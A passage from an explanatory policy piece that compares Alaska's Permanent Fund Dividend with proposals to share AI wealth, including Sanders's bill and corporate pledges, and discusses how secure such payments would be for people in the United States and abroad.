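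Lawsuits have helped Alaskans more over who receives a dividend than over its size. Newcomers won an equal share, but the plaintiffs who sued over the amount in 2016 lost. In September 2026 the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced that people whose criminal convictions had been overturned could ask the state to review dividends they had missed in earlier years. Someone hoping for a grant from Anthropic's fund would have no comparable rule to appeal to.

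How long a rule lasts also depends on whether it is in the constitution or a statute. Alaska's constitution has protected the Permanent Fund's principal for 50 years, while the statutory formula lasted 34. A 2018 state law that caps withdrawals from the fund may be stronger than the formula because it limits spending instead of requiring it, but the Alaska Supreme Court has not considered such a law, according to the Alaska Senate's *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law*.

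Congress could make AI payments more secure than Sanders's bill does without amending the US Constitution. Under the bill, the public would get nothing in any year when Congress failed to act. Social Security, the federal pension program, by contrast, has a permanent appropriation, so retirees are paid unless Congress votes to change the law. Congress can still cut their benefits, but only openly.

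### People in other countries

Sanders's bill says that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth must benefit humanity. But the bill provides only for people in the United States, who are about 4 percent of humanity. Spread over everyone on earth, the $350 billion a year would come to about $43 each.

The windfall clause and the Future of Life Institute's proposed fund would include people everywhere, and Anthropic's fund could, but so far none of them guarantees a payment to anyone abroad. The pledges' main advantage over the bill on this point is that they would allow such payments.

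Other governments can tax AI companies on what they sell locally, as Britain and France already tax some large technology firms. But the United States can retaliate. Canada dropped a 3 percent tax on digital revenue in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A plan that more than 130 countries backed in 2021 would let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers are. It has not taken effect, and Trump rejected the wider agreement it was part of on his first day back in office in January 2025.

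Congress could reserve a tenth of the AI fund's payments for people abroad, which would come to $35 billion a year by Sanders's estimate. But Alaska's dividend has survived largely because the people who receive it vote, and people abroad cannot vote in American elections. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, and those who depended on it had little recourse. A worker in Manila would probably be safer relying on shares that a company had already given to an independent international trust than on a yearly vote in Congress.
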